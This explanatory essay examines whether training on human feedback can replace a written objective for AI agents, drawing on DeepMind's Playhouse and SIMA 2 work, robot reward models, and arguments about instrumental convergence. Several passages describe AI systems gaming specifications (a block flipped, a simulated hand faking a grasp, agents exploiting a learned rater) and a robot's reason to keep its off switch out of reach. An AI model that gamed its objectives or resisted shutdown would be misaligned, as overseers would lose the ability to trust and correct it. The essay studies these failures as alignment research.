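# Can learning from human feedback replace a written objective, and does it answer the worry about instrumental convergence?

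## Written objectives, human feedback and instructions

Methods for learning from human feedback train an artificial agent on people's judgments of its behaviour. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* traces these methods to problems where engineers found it hard to design a formula for success. For example, most readers can say which of two poems they prefer, though nobody can write an equation that picks the better one. Chatbots are the best-known products of this training, but researchers have also applied it to robots and simulated bodies.

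In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell describes what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He objects that people can seldom state their objectives completely and correctly, and that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective will gather resources and defend itself against interference. Some researchers answer that people who can judge a machine's behaviour and give it instructions in plain words don't need to write an objective, and that without a written objective the danger goes away. Others reply that judgments and instructions are also ways of specifying an objective, with their own errors, and that an agent with almost any goal benefits from staying switched on.

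### One household request

Suppose someone tells a household robot, "Set a cup down near me." Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) use almost the same request in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to show why success at everyday tasks is hard to define in code. People can phrase the request in many ways, and a robot can fulfil it in many ways. The colour of the cup doesn't matter, and "near" has no exact meaning.

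The robot is an agent, which Russell defines as an entity that perceives and acts. Thermostats and corporations are also agents in this sense, and an agent need not act on anyone's behalf. The person is the robot's overseer, someone entitled to instruct, judge, correct or stop it. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, describe an agent as interacting with the world in a series of steps. At each step the robot receives an observation, such as a camera image and whatever the person has just said, and takes an action, such as a small movement of its wheels or arm. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action based on everything it has observed and done so far. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and training means adjusting the numbers inside it.

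Reward is a score for what happens, for example one point when the cup is near the person and none otherwise. In reinforcement learning the agent tries actions, some procedure computes the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that the actions which led to high reward become more likely. If r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, a standard version of the method looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

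r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ below 1, the point for the cup counts for less the later it arrives, so even this setting contains a small decision about how much the person minds waiting. Everything else about cups and nearness has to reach the algorithm through r, and the practical problem is where r comes from.

### Code, judgments and words

One answer is a programmed reward, a score that code computes by rules people wrote. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020) uses such a rule in a simulated playroom, to measure agents rather than train them. For an instruction of the form "Put an X near a Y", the program first makes sure that no X starts within a metre of a Y. It then awards one point as soon as any X comes within a metre of any Y, or zero if that doesn't happen within two minutes.

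Applied to a cup and a person, the rule defines "near" as within one metre, whatever the object or the room. The cup only has to be that close for an instant, so a robot that carries it past the person's chair scores a point without setting it down. A cup placed carefully on a side table 1.1 metres away scores nothing. Human players passed the check in 65% of episodes, against 93% for a similar check on lifting objects. Some of those failures may be due to clumsiness or running out of time, but a check that people fail about a third of the time is a poor measure of what a speaker means by "near". Lifting raises a similar problem. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), from the same DeepMind team, points out that a programmer must decide exactly how high counts as a lift, and whether the height should change with the object.

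A programmed reward still has advantages. Anyone can read it, it gives the same answer every time, and a computer can run it millions of times with little processing power. Because it fully specifies what counts as success, the agent only has to learn how to score.

The second source of reward is human judgment. People watch the agent and mark what it did well or badly, and a network called a reward model learns to predict their marks and supplies r in place of the code. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating *what* to achieve from *how* to achieve it. Their approach assumes that machine learning can capture people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The cup request fits both assumptions rather well, because a person who could never define "near" can still see at a glance whether the cup is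 in a sensible place. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives the example of someone who wants a ball "close to" a box. Putting the ball inside the box would bring it closest, but that is almost certainly not what the person meant.

Learning from human feedback still requires someone to choose in advance who the judges are, what they see, and what question they answer. Reducing a judgment to one number compresses many considerations, as Lambert notes, and the preferences behind it drift over time. Raters also make mistakes. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents*, they were close to 90% accurate when they marked recorded attempts as successes or failures.

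The reward model has to extrapolate to every case the human judges never saw. Abramson and colleagues call the judgments "local", because people rate only the behaviour that the current policy produces. Once training has changed the policy, the reward model may be scoring behaviour unlike anything in its data, and the researchers need to collect more judgments.

An instruction given at run time works differently from a written objective or learning from human feedback. "Set a cup down near me" does not specify which cup or surface to use, or that the cup should be clean, the right way up and not on top of a laptop, so the robot has to infer all of this. But the overseer can change the request in a second, without retraining the robot, and can add "no, the other side" when it gets it wrong. The intended goal of an instruction-following agent is to do what its overseers currently ask, as they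 mean it.

But a robot receives an instruction as part of its observation, alongside the camera image, and not as a score. The instruction moves the arm only because earlier training made the policy respond to words in that way. Instructions therefore cannot replace training, and anyone who proposes to tell an agent what to do has to explain how the agent learned to follow instructions. Abramson and colleagues combined instructions with training in a simulated house, where one group of people gave the agent instructions and raters then judged whether it had moved towards the goal.

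### What was trained, what was learned and what was asked

Arguments about feedback often treat three different things as one: the training signal (the scores or judgments that adjusted the policy), the goal the agent has after training, and the instruction it receives in use. Someone who says "we rewarded it for being helpful, so it wants to help, so it will stop when we tell it to" moves from the signal to the goal, and from the goal to obeying the instruction, without giving a reason for either step.

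Textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximise a reward, which encourages people to treat the reward signal as the agent's goal. Alexander Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, objects that reward acts on an agent by strengthening whatever computations came before it. If a person presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in the bin, the presses strengthen the habits of spotting rubbish and picking it up, but this does not guarantee that the robot will come to pursue button presses. Turner limits the argument to one class of training algorithms, holds the underlying model tentatively, and accepts that some agents could end up pursuing reward itself. Still, it is hard to dispute that the signal and the goal are separate, and that knowing one is not enough to determine the other.

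An agent's "goal" can be defined by its behaviour, without claims about its inner life. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) call an agent's behaviour consistent with a goal if an observer can view the agent as performing that task well. Behaviour on the same training data can be consistent with several goals. *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a short essay on what drives AI behaviour, adds that differences between motives matter most after training, when those that had produced identical behaviour can lead to very different behaviour.

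In recent work on robots, the training signal, the instruction and the goal a model learned all differed. A vision-language-action model is a network that turns camera images and a short command directly into robot movements. Such models usually learn by imitation, so the training signal measures how closely their movements match those in recorded demonstrations. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes demonstrations in which the red object was at the bottom, so the word "red" went together with a downward movement. When the red object was moved to the top, one model, GR00T-N1.6, followed instructions about position 100% of the time but instructions about colour only 5% of the time. The instruction was to go to the red object, but the model had learned to move down at the word "red". Both behaviours matched the demonstrations, and so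 satisfied the training signal, as long as the red object stayed at the bottom.

A habit of this kind involves no planning, so "goal" is a generous word for it, and it is weak evidence about what a more capable agent would pursue. The case is more useful as a warning about testing. *LangForce* (2026) reports that a robot model trained on camera images alone, with the instructions hidden, succeeded in 44.6% of attempts across 24 simulated tasks. A version that could read the instructions succeeded in 47.8%. The test scenes resembled the training scenes so closely that the images alone nearly determined what to do. A respectable score was therefore almost no evidence that the model followed instructions.

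To find out, testers have to keep the scene the same and change the request. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) pairs familiar layouts with different but feasible tasks, and finds that models repeat the behaviour they learned for the scene. Its method for strengthening the influence of the instruction reduces these failures, so the fault can be at least partly corrected. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026), published in November, still finds policies that carry out a familiar task when the instruction is missing or changed, and others in which a familiar phrase triggers a familiar movement. Its correction is more selective, strengthening the link between the words and what the camera shows while suppressing the shortcut from the words straight to a movement.

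### Goals, means and the ways they go wrong

A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues as a means to something else. If the robot's final goal is to have a cup near the person, then opening the cupboard and keeping its battery charged are both instrumental goals. Opening the cupboard helps with few goals other than fetching things, but a charged battery helps with nearly any goal, and the worry about control starts from this difference.

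*Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that agents with very different final goals tend to share some instrumental goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) quotes Nick Bostrom's formulation of it.

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on a stated or learned objective in a way its designers did not intend. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) give an example in *Specification gaming*. A robot arm was rewarded for the height of a red block's underside, and it earned the reward by flipping the block over instead of stacking it.

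*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a different goal from the one its training rewarded. For example, a robot rewarded for bringing cups to its owner, who always sat at the kitchen table during training, might keep delivering them to the table when the owner calls from the sofa.

Specification gaming starts with a fault in the objective. It is part of the wider specification problem, which is the difficulty of stating what people want so that an agent optimising the statement does what they want. Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the objective has no fault. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the example of a game-playing agent that received reward if and only if it collected a coin. The agent learned to go to the end of the level, because that was where the coin had been. The two failures can occur together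 when an agent trained on a flawed objective departs even from that objective.

### Two questions

Whether human feedback can replace a written objective is a separate question from whether an agent trained on that feedback still has reason to seek control.

Leike and colleagues come close to treating these two questions as one. They list an agent's incentive to prevent its own shutdown among the specification problems, next to cheating when nobody is watching, and they aim to remove all of these problems with a learned reward. They support this aim with a short existence proof. Call a complete record of an agent's observations and actions a history, and let H be the set of histories in which the agent behaves as intended and avoids every problem on the list. If H is not empty, then some reward function makes good behaviour optimal. This function rewards the agent every few steps if and only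 if the history so far belongs to H. An agent that is optimal for that function never tries to prevent its own shutdown.

The proof is sound, but it leaves two harder claims unproven. The first is that people's judgments would ever produce that reward function, which bears on whether feedback can replace a written objective. Leike and colleagues say they are assuming this. The second is that training on the right function would yield an agent that pursues what the function rewards. Turner's argument and the coin example both give reason to doubt this second claim.

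The robot that moves down at the word "red" has failed to learn what people meant, but it has no reason to seek control of anything. A robot can also understand the cup request perfectly and still have a reason to resist being switched off. If its final goal is a cup near the person, it has some reason to keep the switch out of reach, because it cannot deliver the cup once somebody has switched it off. If its final goal is to do what the person currently asks, then "stop" is one more request, and that reason seems to disappear. When the overseer wants to stop the robot, they need it to be deferential, which means that it lets people correct or stop it even when carrying on would better serve its current goal. Much of the disagreement is about whether training on human judgments can produce a deferential agent, and how anyone could distinguish it from a robot whose final goal is only to deliver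 the cup.

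## How human judgments replaced a programmed reward in a simulated house

Whether human feedback can replace a written objective is partly a practical question, and researchers have been trying it since at least 2009. The early systems handled only simple settings, largely because a learning algorithm may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, more than people can feasibly judge.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues asked people to judge less than 1% of an agent's behaviour and trained a reward model to predict their judgments of the rest. In 2022, a team at DeepMind used a version of this method in a simulated house, where people made up their own requests.

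### Turning choices into scores

A rater in the 2017 experiments watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The rater could also call them equal or decline to compare them. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons because they found people compare clips more consistently than they score them. As the answers came in, the agent kept practising and the reward model kept adjusting to fit them.

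Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each clip a utility U, a number for how good the rater finds it, and supposes that the chance of preferring clip B to clip A depends only on the difference between their utilities:

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(B) − U(A)))

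The right-hand side is the logistic function of U(B) − U(A). If the two utilities are equal, the chance is 50%. If U(B) is higher by 2, the chance is 1/(1 + e^−2), which is about 1/1.135, or 88%. In much the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how likely each is to win.

Training infers the utilities from the raters' choices. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. If the model puts B's utility 2 above A's, the penalty is 0.13 if the rater picked B and 2.13 if the rater picked A, so confident mistakes change the model most. Christiano and colleagues defined the utility of a clip as the sum of the rewards for its individual steps. Fitting the choices therefore also produces the reward for each step that the learning algorithm needs.

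The formula uses only differences between utilities, so adding 100 to every utility would change nothing. A reward model of this kind ranks behaviour, but its scores don't show whether any of it is acceptable. A rater who dislikes both clips can only choose the less bad one, call them equal or skip the pair.

The formula also implies that raters almost never make a mistake when one clip is far better. But people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This lowers the 88% in the example to about 84% and keeps the prediction from exceeding 95%, however large the difference in utility.

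They first tried the method on tasks that already had a programmed reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the programmed reward. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are hard to judge.

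The backflip is a better test of the idea, because it had no programmed reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to flip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works with raters who don't know what the algorithm needs.

In another experiment, Christiano and colleagues collected all the human comparisons at the start of training. An agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the game's objective, and the agent maximised that part. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback while the agent learns.

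### Progress and mistakes in the Playhouse

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, DeepMind's 2022 study, adapted the method to conversations such as one in which somebody asks for a cup, changes their mind and then asks what colour the sofa is. These are much harder to compare with each other than one-second clips of a robot's leg.

The study took place in the Playhouse, a simulated home whose layout and hundreds of recognisable objects the software rearranged for each session. Two players each controlled a figure that could walk about, carry things and chat. One player, the setter, gave instructions or asked questions, and the other, the solver, tried to follow or answer them. Setters sometimes made up their own requests and sometimes worked from a prompt such as "Ask the other player to hand you something".

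Training began with imitation. Pairs of people played together, and a network learned to copy the human solvers' movements and words. According to DeepMind, agents that skip this phase move at random and talk nonsense, which makes it nearly impossible to give them feedback.

People then played as setters while the imitating agent played as solver. In some sessions, another person watched from the agent's point of view, took control when the agent was failing, finished the task and handed control back. The project gathered more than 25 years of interaction from hundreds of participants.

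Next, raters watched recordings and marked the moments when the solver made progress towards the goal or moved away from it. For example, when a setter asked the solver to put a tissue roll in the bathtub, raters gave a positive mark for picking up the roll and a negative mark for dropping it on the floor. The raters made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, about 14 for each five-minute episode. Most episodes had only one rater.

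The marks don't fit the 2017 method directly, because nobody compared two clips. Abramson and colleagues considered asking people to compare whole episodes, but episodes with different rooms, conversations and tasks are too dissimilar to compare meaningfully. Starting both from the same arrangement would help only briefly, because they soon diverge, and restoring the arrangement is tedious with a real robot. So the team compared two moments of the same episode.

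The inter-temporal Bradley-Terry model estimates U(t), the utility of everything that has happened up to moment t. If a rater made only positive marks between an earlier moment t₁ and a later moment t₂, training treats the rater as preferring t₂. The model assigns that preference a probability equal to the logistic function of U(t₂) − U(t₁). If all the marks in between are negative, training treats the rater as preferring t₁. It skips pairs with both kinds of mark between them. Where there are no marks, it penalises any change in U, so that U stays roughly level while nothing notable happens.

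The team also created examples of mistakes by replacing either the setter's instruction or the solver's words with text from another episode, so that the behaviour no longer fitted the conversation. They did this in about a third of the episodes they gave the reward model. Without such examples, the model could presumably do quite well by giving a high score whenever the solver lifted an object, whatever the setter had asked for.

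The agent's reward at each step is the change in utility:

r(t) = U(t + 1) − U(t)

Suppose the request is for a cup, and U starts at 0. U rises to 1.5 when the agent picks up the cup, falls to 0.5 when the agent drops it, and rises to 2.5 when the agent sets it down in the right place. Each reward is the change in U, so the rewards are +1.5, −1 and +2, which add up to 2.5. In general, the intermediate values cancel, and the rewards for an episode sum to the final utility minus the initial one. An agent therefore can't build up a large total by repeatedly picking up and dropping the cup, provided U returns to its old value each time. The cancellation is only approximate in training, because the algorithm discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.96 per step.

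The team also tried a simpler design, which trained a network to predict the marks themselves and used those predictions as reward. The resulting agents did better than agents trained only by imitation but clearly worse than agents trained on the change in U.

Reinforcement learning takes far more practice than people could supply live, so the agent practised against recordings. The software recreated the starting layout of an old session and replayed the human setter's actions step by step while the agent acted freely. Raters were told to count a relevant question as progress, such as asking which of two balls the setter meant, but a recorded setter could not answer or react to the agent in any other way. The team also trained a network to imitate setters. Agents that practised with this network did as well with live people as agents that practised with recordings, but did worse on a set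 of difficult requests.

### Results with people and with scripts

The final test paired people with agents for five-minute sessions. The people, called setters, gave about 3.5 instructions per session and judged whether the agent had succeeded. This is a good way to measure success at a request with a phrase like "near me", since the speaker decides what the words meant.

The agent succeeded 89% of the time, which the paper gives as 93% of the human rate in one place and 92% in another. Either figure puts the human rate at roughly 96%. The agent also did significantly better than one trained by imitation alone, and finished sooner.

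Automatic tests show more clearly how much the feedback added. In one, a script checked whether the agent had put one object next to another. With imitation alone, the agent stopped improving after about 700,000 updates. Adding reinforcement learning from the reward model roughly doubled the success rate, even though the agent never received reward from the scripted check. The agent also beat an imitation agent with more than twice as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in its network), so a larger network alone would not have produced the same gain. Improvements were larger for physical tasks than for answering questions.

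The team then repeated the cycle on a single task, building towers. They collected 55,000 episodes with the imitation agent, used them to train a reward model and a new agent, and then collected another 66,000 episodes with the new agent for a second round. DeepMind reports success rates of 28% for imitation, 57% after the first round and 72% after the second, compared with 61% for human players. The agent therefore outperformed the average player at a task for which people supplied all the judgments. Repeating the cycle with the new agent's episodes also corrects the problem seen in Pong. However, the two rounds required 121,000 episodes for one kind of request.

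Abramson and colleagues' most relevant test of whether feedback can replace a written objective compared agents trained on human feedback with agents trained on programmed rewards. The programmed rewards covered six scripted tasks: going somewhere, lifting an object, positioning one object by another, naming a colour, counting, and reporting whether something was present. The agents trained on these rewards did well on the six tasks but poorly on 162 situations from recorded sessions in which people had tried to give the agent difficult requests. Each agent continued each situation ten times, and raters judged the outcomes. The agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained by imitation on both kinds of test.

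The two groups of agents differed in their training requests as well as their source of reward. The feedback-trained agents practised on a huge variety of requests in people's own words, while the scripted agents practised on six templates. Abramson and colleagues themselves suggest that the scripted agents failed because they could not generalise to the variety of human requests. Training both groups on the same requests would have been a cleaner experiment and might have shown a smaller gap.

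That experiment would be very hard to run, however, for a reason that favours feedback. Somebody would have to write a program that recognises success for "Build a tower with white objects in the living room" and for every other request a setter might invent, whereas a rater can judge success by watching. So the result is good evidence that people can't write enough programmed rewards to cover ordinary conversation, and that a reward model can cover much of what they leave out. It doesn't establish that programmed rewards work less well where people can write them.

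### What people still had to specify

Under their written rules, the Playhouse raters were to mark a moment as positive when the solver completed an instruction or made progress toward completing it, and as negative when the solver made a clear mistake or did something irrelevant.

The rules came with a worked example about putting an orange duck on a bedroom shelf. Picking up any other object was a mistake, and so was wandering into another room or knocking things over. People who ask for a duck don't say to leave everything else alone, and programmed rewards tend to miss such unstated expectations. This one reached the agent either because someone at DeepMind wrote it down or because raters would have marked those mistakes anyway, and the study can't separate the two. But unlike with a programmed reward, a person reads the rules and can apply "clear mistake" to cases the writer never considered.

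The team also had to decide what a mark means. Their model weights every mark equally, so entering the right room can count as much as finishing the task, and it assumes that nothing changed during a stretch without marks. The raters never agreed to these interpretations, and someone who stops marking might be bored or unsure.

The agent also learned a good deal from imitation. It first learned to copy human players and kept training to do so throughout the reinforcement learning, and the team penalised it for drifting too far from the human pattern of when to speak. Much of its sensible behaviour may therefore come from copying people who were already behaving sensibly. The 89% reflects imitation and feedback together, and the study had no agent that learned from feedback alone.

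The 2017 experiments involved similar choices on a smaller scale. A simulated robot whose session ends when it falls over can learn from the ending that falling is bad, so Christiano and colleagues removed such endings. They also told raters of a four-legged robot to prefer clips in which it stood upright. This worked better than the programmed reward's bonus for staying upright, which suggests that human judgment has advantages, but the researchers were still telling raters what to prefer. Raters can also judge only what they see, as researchers found when a simulated hand learned to look as though it was grasping an object.

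Abramson and colleagues describe two limits of their method. First, the judgments are local, a problem that the second round of tower building helped to correct. Second, the agent may become short-sighted on long tasks, because raters tend to mark what is easy to see at that moment. It may avoid any step that people usually mark as a mistake, even when that step is the only way to reach the goal.

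The orange duck task shows how easily this could happen. If a ball is blocking the shelf, the solver has to move it first, but the rules list picking up an object other than the duck as a negative event. A hurried rater might not make the exception that a thoughtful one would. The discount factor of 0.96 per step adds to the problem, because a reward 100 steps away counts for less than 2% of an immediate one. Even a reward model that scored long-term effects very accurately would have trouble training this agent to wait.

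### After the Playhouse

DeepMind's next agents acted in commercial video games instead of the Playhouse. The first, SIMA, learned from annotated recordings of people playing and could follow hundreds of short instructions, such as "Go to the campfire". Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) announced a successor built on Gemini, the company's large language model, and presented it as a gaming companion as well as an agent that follows instructions. It can talk with users, ask what they mean and work out that a house "colored like a ripe tomato" is the red one.

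*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that first learned from human gameplay, with some dialogue and reasoning that Gemini wrote. It then went through reinforcement learning, the main stage, on tasks that each came with a function to check for success, and these checks supplied the reward. People suggested many of the tasks and their ratings helped to evaluate the agent, but human feedback was not central to its training.

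The agent roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA and came close to that of experienced human players, so programmed rewards can work well when people write enough of them and the agent starts from a model that already understands language. But the evaluation had familiar problems. Many of its tests check for particular text on the screen, and the team had to make them stricter, so some now require the text to stay there for several seconds and others require the agent to stop acting once it has finished. A robot that carries a cup past someone's chair without setting it down would fail such a test.

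In a later stage, SIMA 2 used learned judgments instead of coded checks, to let the agent improve without further human demonstrations. One copy of Gemini proposed tasks, the agent attempted them, and another copy scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The SIMA Team adjusted the scoring instructions until the scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of recordings. Human judgments therefore shaped the reward only indirectly, through written instructions that a model interpreted.

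In ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on, it initially succeeded at less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds it passed the threshold on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. But the Gemini rater that supplied the training reward also supplied these scores, so an agent that had learned to exploit the rater's mistakes would show the same improvement. When people instructed the trained agent by hand, it got much further through the game than before and built a shelter within an hour. This is better evidence because the game's own rules, not the rater, determine whether a shelter exists.

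Work on real robots in 2026 has sought either to collect richer human judgments or to replace the human judge. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They found that often neither of two attempts is clearly better overall. One robot might move a slice of toast with its gripper instead of the spatula, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. So the researchers let raters name the qualities to judge, such as speed or carefulness, and state a preference on each. For the toast task, raters made nearly 1,500 judgments on 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 labels.

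The reward model applies the Bradley-Terry formula separately to each label, and the policy learns what attempts with different scores on each quality look like. On four tasks with real robots, the method did 38 percentage points better than the next best alternative. Robots that learned only from success or failure put the tableware in the right places but often dropped the plates.

The advantage over a single overall preference is less certain in simulation. In a task that involved sorting objects into containers, the new method succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 79% for overall preferences, a difference well within the margin of error. When Torne and colleagues used a different procedure to train the policy from the same multi-part reward model, it succeeded only 18% of the time, so a good model of what people want is evidently not much use without a good training procedure.

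Human raters remain slow and expensive, and several groups have tried to do without them. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) tested 22 vision-language models, which take in images or video along with text, as judges of robot videos. Each model rated the robot's progress from 1 to 5, and none did well across all tasks. The researchers also trained their own rater, RoboReward 8B, partly on videos of successful attempts that they paired with the wrong instruction, much as the Playhouse team had done.

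They then trained a real robot arm with rewards from different judges and measured its success over 20 trials per task:

| Source of reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

The gap between the person and RoboReward 8B could be partly luck, since 75% and 50% are only 15 and 10 successes out of 20. The gap between the person and the Gemini model is too large for luck to explain. The two AI raters were closer on the researchers' benchmark, with average errors of 0.67 and 0.91 points on the five-point scale. A modest difference in a judge's accuracy can apparently decide whether a robot learns the task at all. In simulation, Lee and colleagues also found a strong correlation between a judge's accuracy and how well the robot learned.

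The Gemini model in that test is now old. Google lists success detection among the specialities of its successor, ER 1.6, and Google DeepMind (2026) says the July release, ER 2, tracks a robot's progress until a task is done. The 10% figure is therefore a poor guide to what current AI raters can do, though the human scores remain a useful target for them.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) improved on RoboReward in *Robometer*. They trained a rater on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, using comparisons generated by software. The rater was trained to score a successful attempt above a failed one, the right task above the wrong one, and a video playing forwards above one that runs backwards partway through. Training with its rewards raised a robot's success rate on a simple task from 20% to 85% in 45 minutes or less, compared with 55% using a smaller version of RoboReward.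 The older rater often gave full marks when the robot picked up the wrong object, so training reinforced the mistake.

Robometer needs no new human ratings, but people still chose how it measures progress. For successful demonstrations, progress is the fraction of the video that has elapsed, so the halfway point counts as half done even if the demonstrator spent the first half reaching for the cup. This approximation is convenient and seems to work well, but no one watching the video would define progress that way.

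Programmed rewards have also returned, now combined with learned ones. *CoRe* (2026) automatically generates a formal reward from a description of the task, revises it during training, and learns a second reward from a vision-language model's preferences between images. The robot trains on the sum of the two.

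## The argument that telling an agent what we want is enough

The agents in the Playhouse learned from people's judgments and took requests in people's own words. Some researchers believe that the same combination, in a much more capable agent, would remove the danger as well as the need to write an objective. Their argument has four premises:

1. Capable agents can tell what people mean by an instruction.
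2. Training on human feedback makes agents act on that understanding.
3. An agent that acts on it will not pursue subgoals its overseers would reject, because "stop" is also an instruction.
4. Overseers can correct any remaining errors by giving further instructions.

The fourth premise can make up for errors in the other three only if the agent is willing to take correction, because more instructions can't do much about an agent that doesn't follow them. If the agent is willing, somebody can rephrase a request it misread, so perhaps the first three premises only need to be roughly true.

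Separate theory and experiments on agents' goals address whether feedback produces that willingness and whether a willing agent would still have reasons to seek control. The first and last premises are mostly about language, specifically how much agents understand of what people say and how much people can fix by saying more.

### What capable agents understand

Older warnings about AI often feature a machine that takes its goal literally. In an example of Russell's that Thorstad discusses, people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and within weeks it gives every living person tumours because that is the fastest way to test drugs. Thorstad replies that such a crude mistake is easy to imagine if people have to write the goal as code, but that nobody has shown that a superintelligent machine would understand people so poorly that it needed its goals in that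 form.

To illustrate the point, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model already far from the best available, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When Thorstad asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it refused, explaining that the purpose was to save lives and not to cause needless harm.

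Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini made a similar case in 2023 for language agents, which use a language model to plan and choose their actions. Thorstad reports that they stressed that language models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding. This makes the models much less likely to exploit a mistake in a goal's wording.

The cancer exchange is good evidence that GPT-4o could infer what people mean. It is weaker evidence of what an agent built on GPT-4o would do with a laboratory and several months, because Thorstad only asked the model to describe its conduct. A second example has the same problem. In an earlier experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring chests when keys were plentiful. GPT-4o described this to Thorstad as a poor strategy, because the game gives points for opening chests. But GPT-4o already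 had the scoring rule, which the original agent had to work out from experience.

Thorstad accepts that agents will sometimes have flawed goals, but he denies that the known examples come close to the kind of flaw that would lead an agent to disempower humanity.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett drew a further conclusion from progress in language models. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, had often stressed how hard it would be to specify a function that scores outcomes as people would. Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to being such a function, since anybody could describe an outcome to it and get a judgment about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He claimed that people could use these judgments, for instance to train another system, and not just that the model had some internal grasp of human values.

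Robotics has since moved in this direction. One copy of Gemini, a language model, scores videos of SIMA 2's attempts in place of a programmed reward. Barnett's argument therefore supports the view that people don't need a written objective, at least for tasks that a model can judge well. It is less relevant to whether the agent that receives those scores will come to want what they measure.

### Knowing and caring

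MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky replied to Barnett that getting human values into an AI's preferences is a different task from getting them into its predictions, and that MIRI had always meant the first. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had made this distinction in a 2013 essay, *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. Part of the dispute with Barnett was about MIRI's past statements, which have little bearing on whether telling an agent what we want is enough.

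Bensinger's point rules out only the inference from "the agent knows what we mean" to "the agent will do what we mean". A con artist may understand a victim's wishes very well without caring about them. Similarly, an agent could predict that its overseers would hate a plan and still carry it out if its goals gave their reaction no weight. Anyone who cites GPT-4o's answer about cancer as proof that a superintelligent system would behave well makes this inference, unless they give a separate reason to think the system would act on its understanding.

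But Bensinger's point doesn't show that capable agents will be indifferent to what people mean. It is also compatible with the weaker claim that an agent with a good concept of what people mean is easier to train to act on it. In 2013 Bensinger pictured programmers who had to settle an AI's goals while it was still too simple to understand what they intended. By the time it could understand, it would already have other goals and no reason to replace them. Language models, by contrast, first learn a great deal about people from text, and most of the training that shapes their conduct comes afterwards.

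The philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks this order matters. He grants that an agent can know what helpfulness is without being motivated by it. But he notes that natural selection could not have aimed human motives directly at reproductive success, because humans had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. A language model learns early what "helpfulness" and "honesty" mean, which makes it more likely that these concepts will structure its motives.

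Carlsmith also points out that in current models, fairly basic training on human feedback has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to situations outside the training data. He complains that pessimists count each case of strange behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the many cases of good behaviour as evidence that it is easy. This seems fair, though we would also expect an agent that behaves well for the wrong reasons to behave well in ordinary situations.

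Even a harmless system can contain the information needed to interpret a word and fail to act on it. The robot model that moved down at the word "red" belongs to a family that usually starts from networks trained on images and text. Such a network can presumably point out a red object when asked, but the demonstrations hadn't connected that ability to how the arm moved.

### The case for correction

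Supporters of instruction-following accept that an agent may not understand every request the first time. They compare the agent to a good employee, who repeats an unclear request back before starting and asks before making a decision for the boss, even one the boss would probably like. A good employee also doesn't raise sales of one product by ruining sales of another just because nobody mentioned the other. The agent would likewise do what its overseers mean and check with them when it is unsure.

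Telling an agent what we want has clear advantages over giving it a complete set of human values. Nobody has to settle what a good future looks like before switching the agent on. Overseers can ask it what it expects a plan to lead to, tell it to be honest about its aims, and stop it if they dislike the answers. If the agent is even partly inclined to obey, they can use that inclination to find and fix its other faults.

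Supporters generally assume that agents will improve gradually, over months or years, giving people time to question each version and retrain it before it can manipulate them. A sudden jump in ability would leave much less time to correct an agent.

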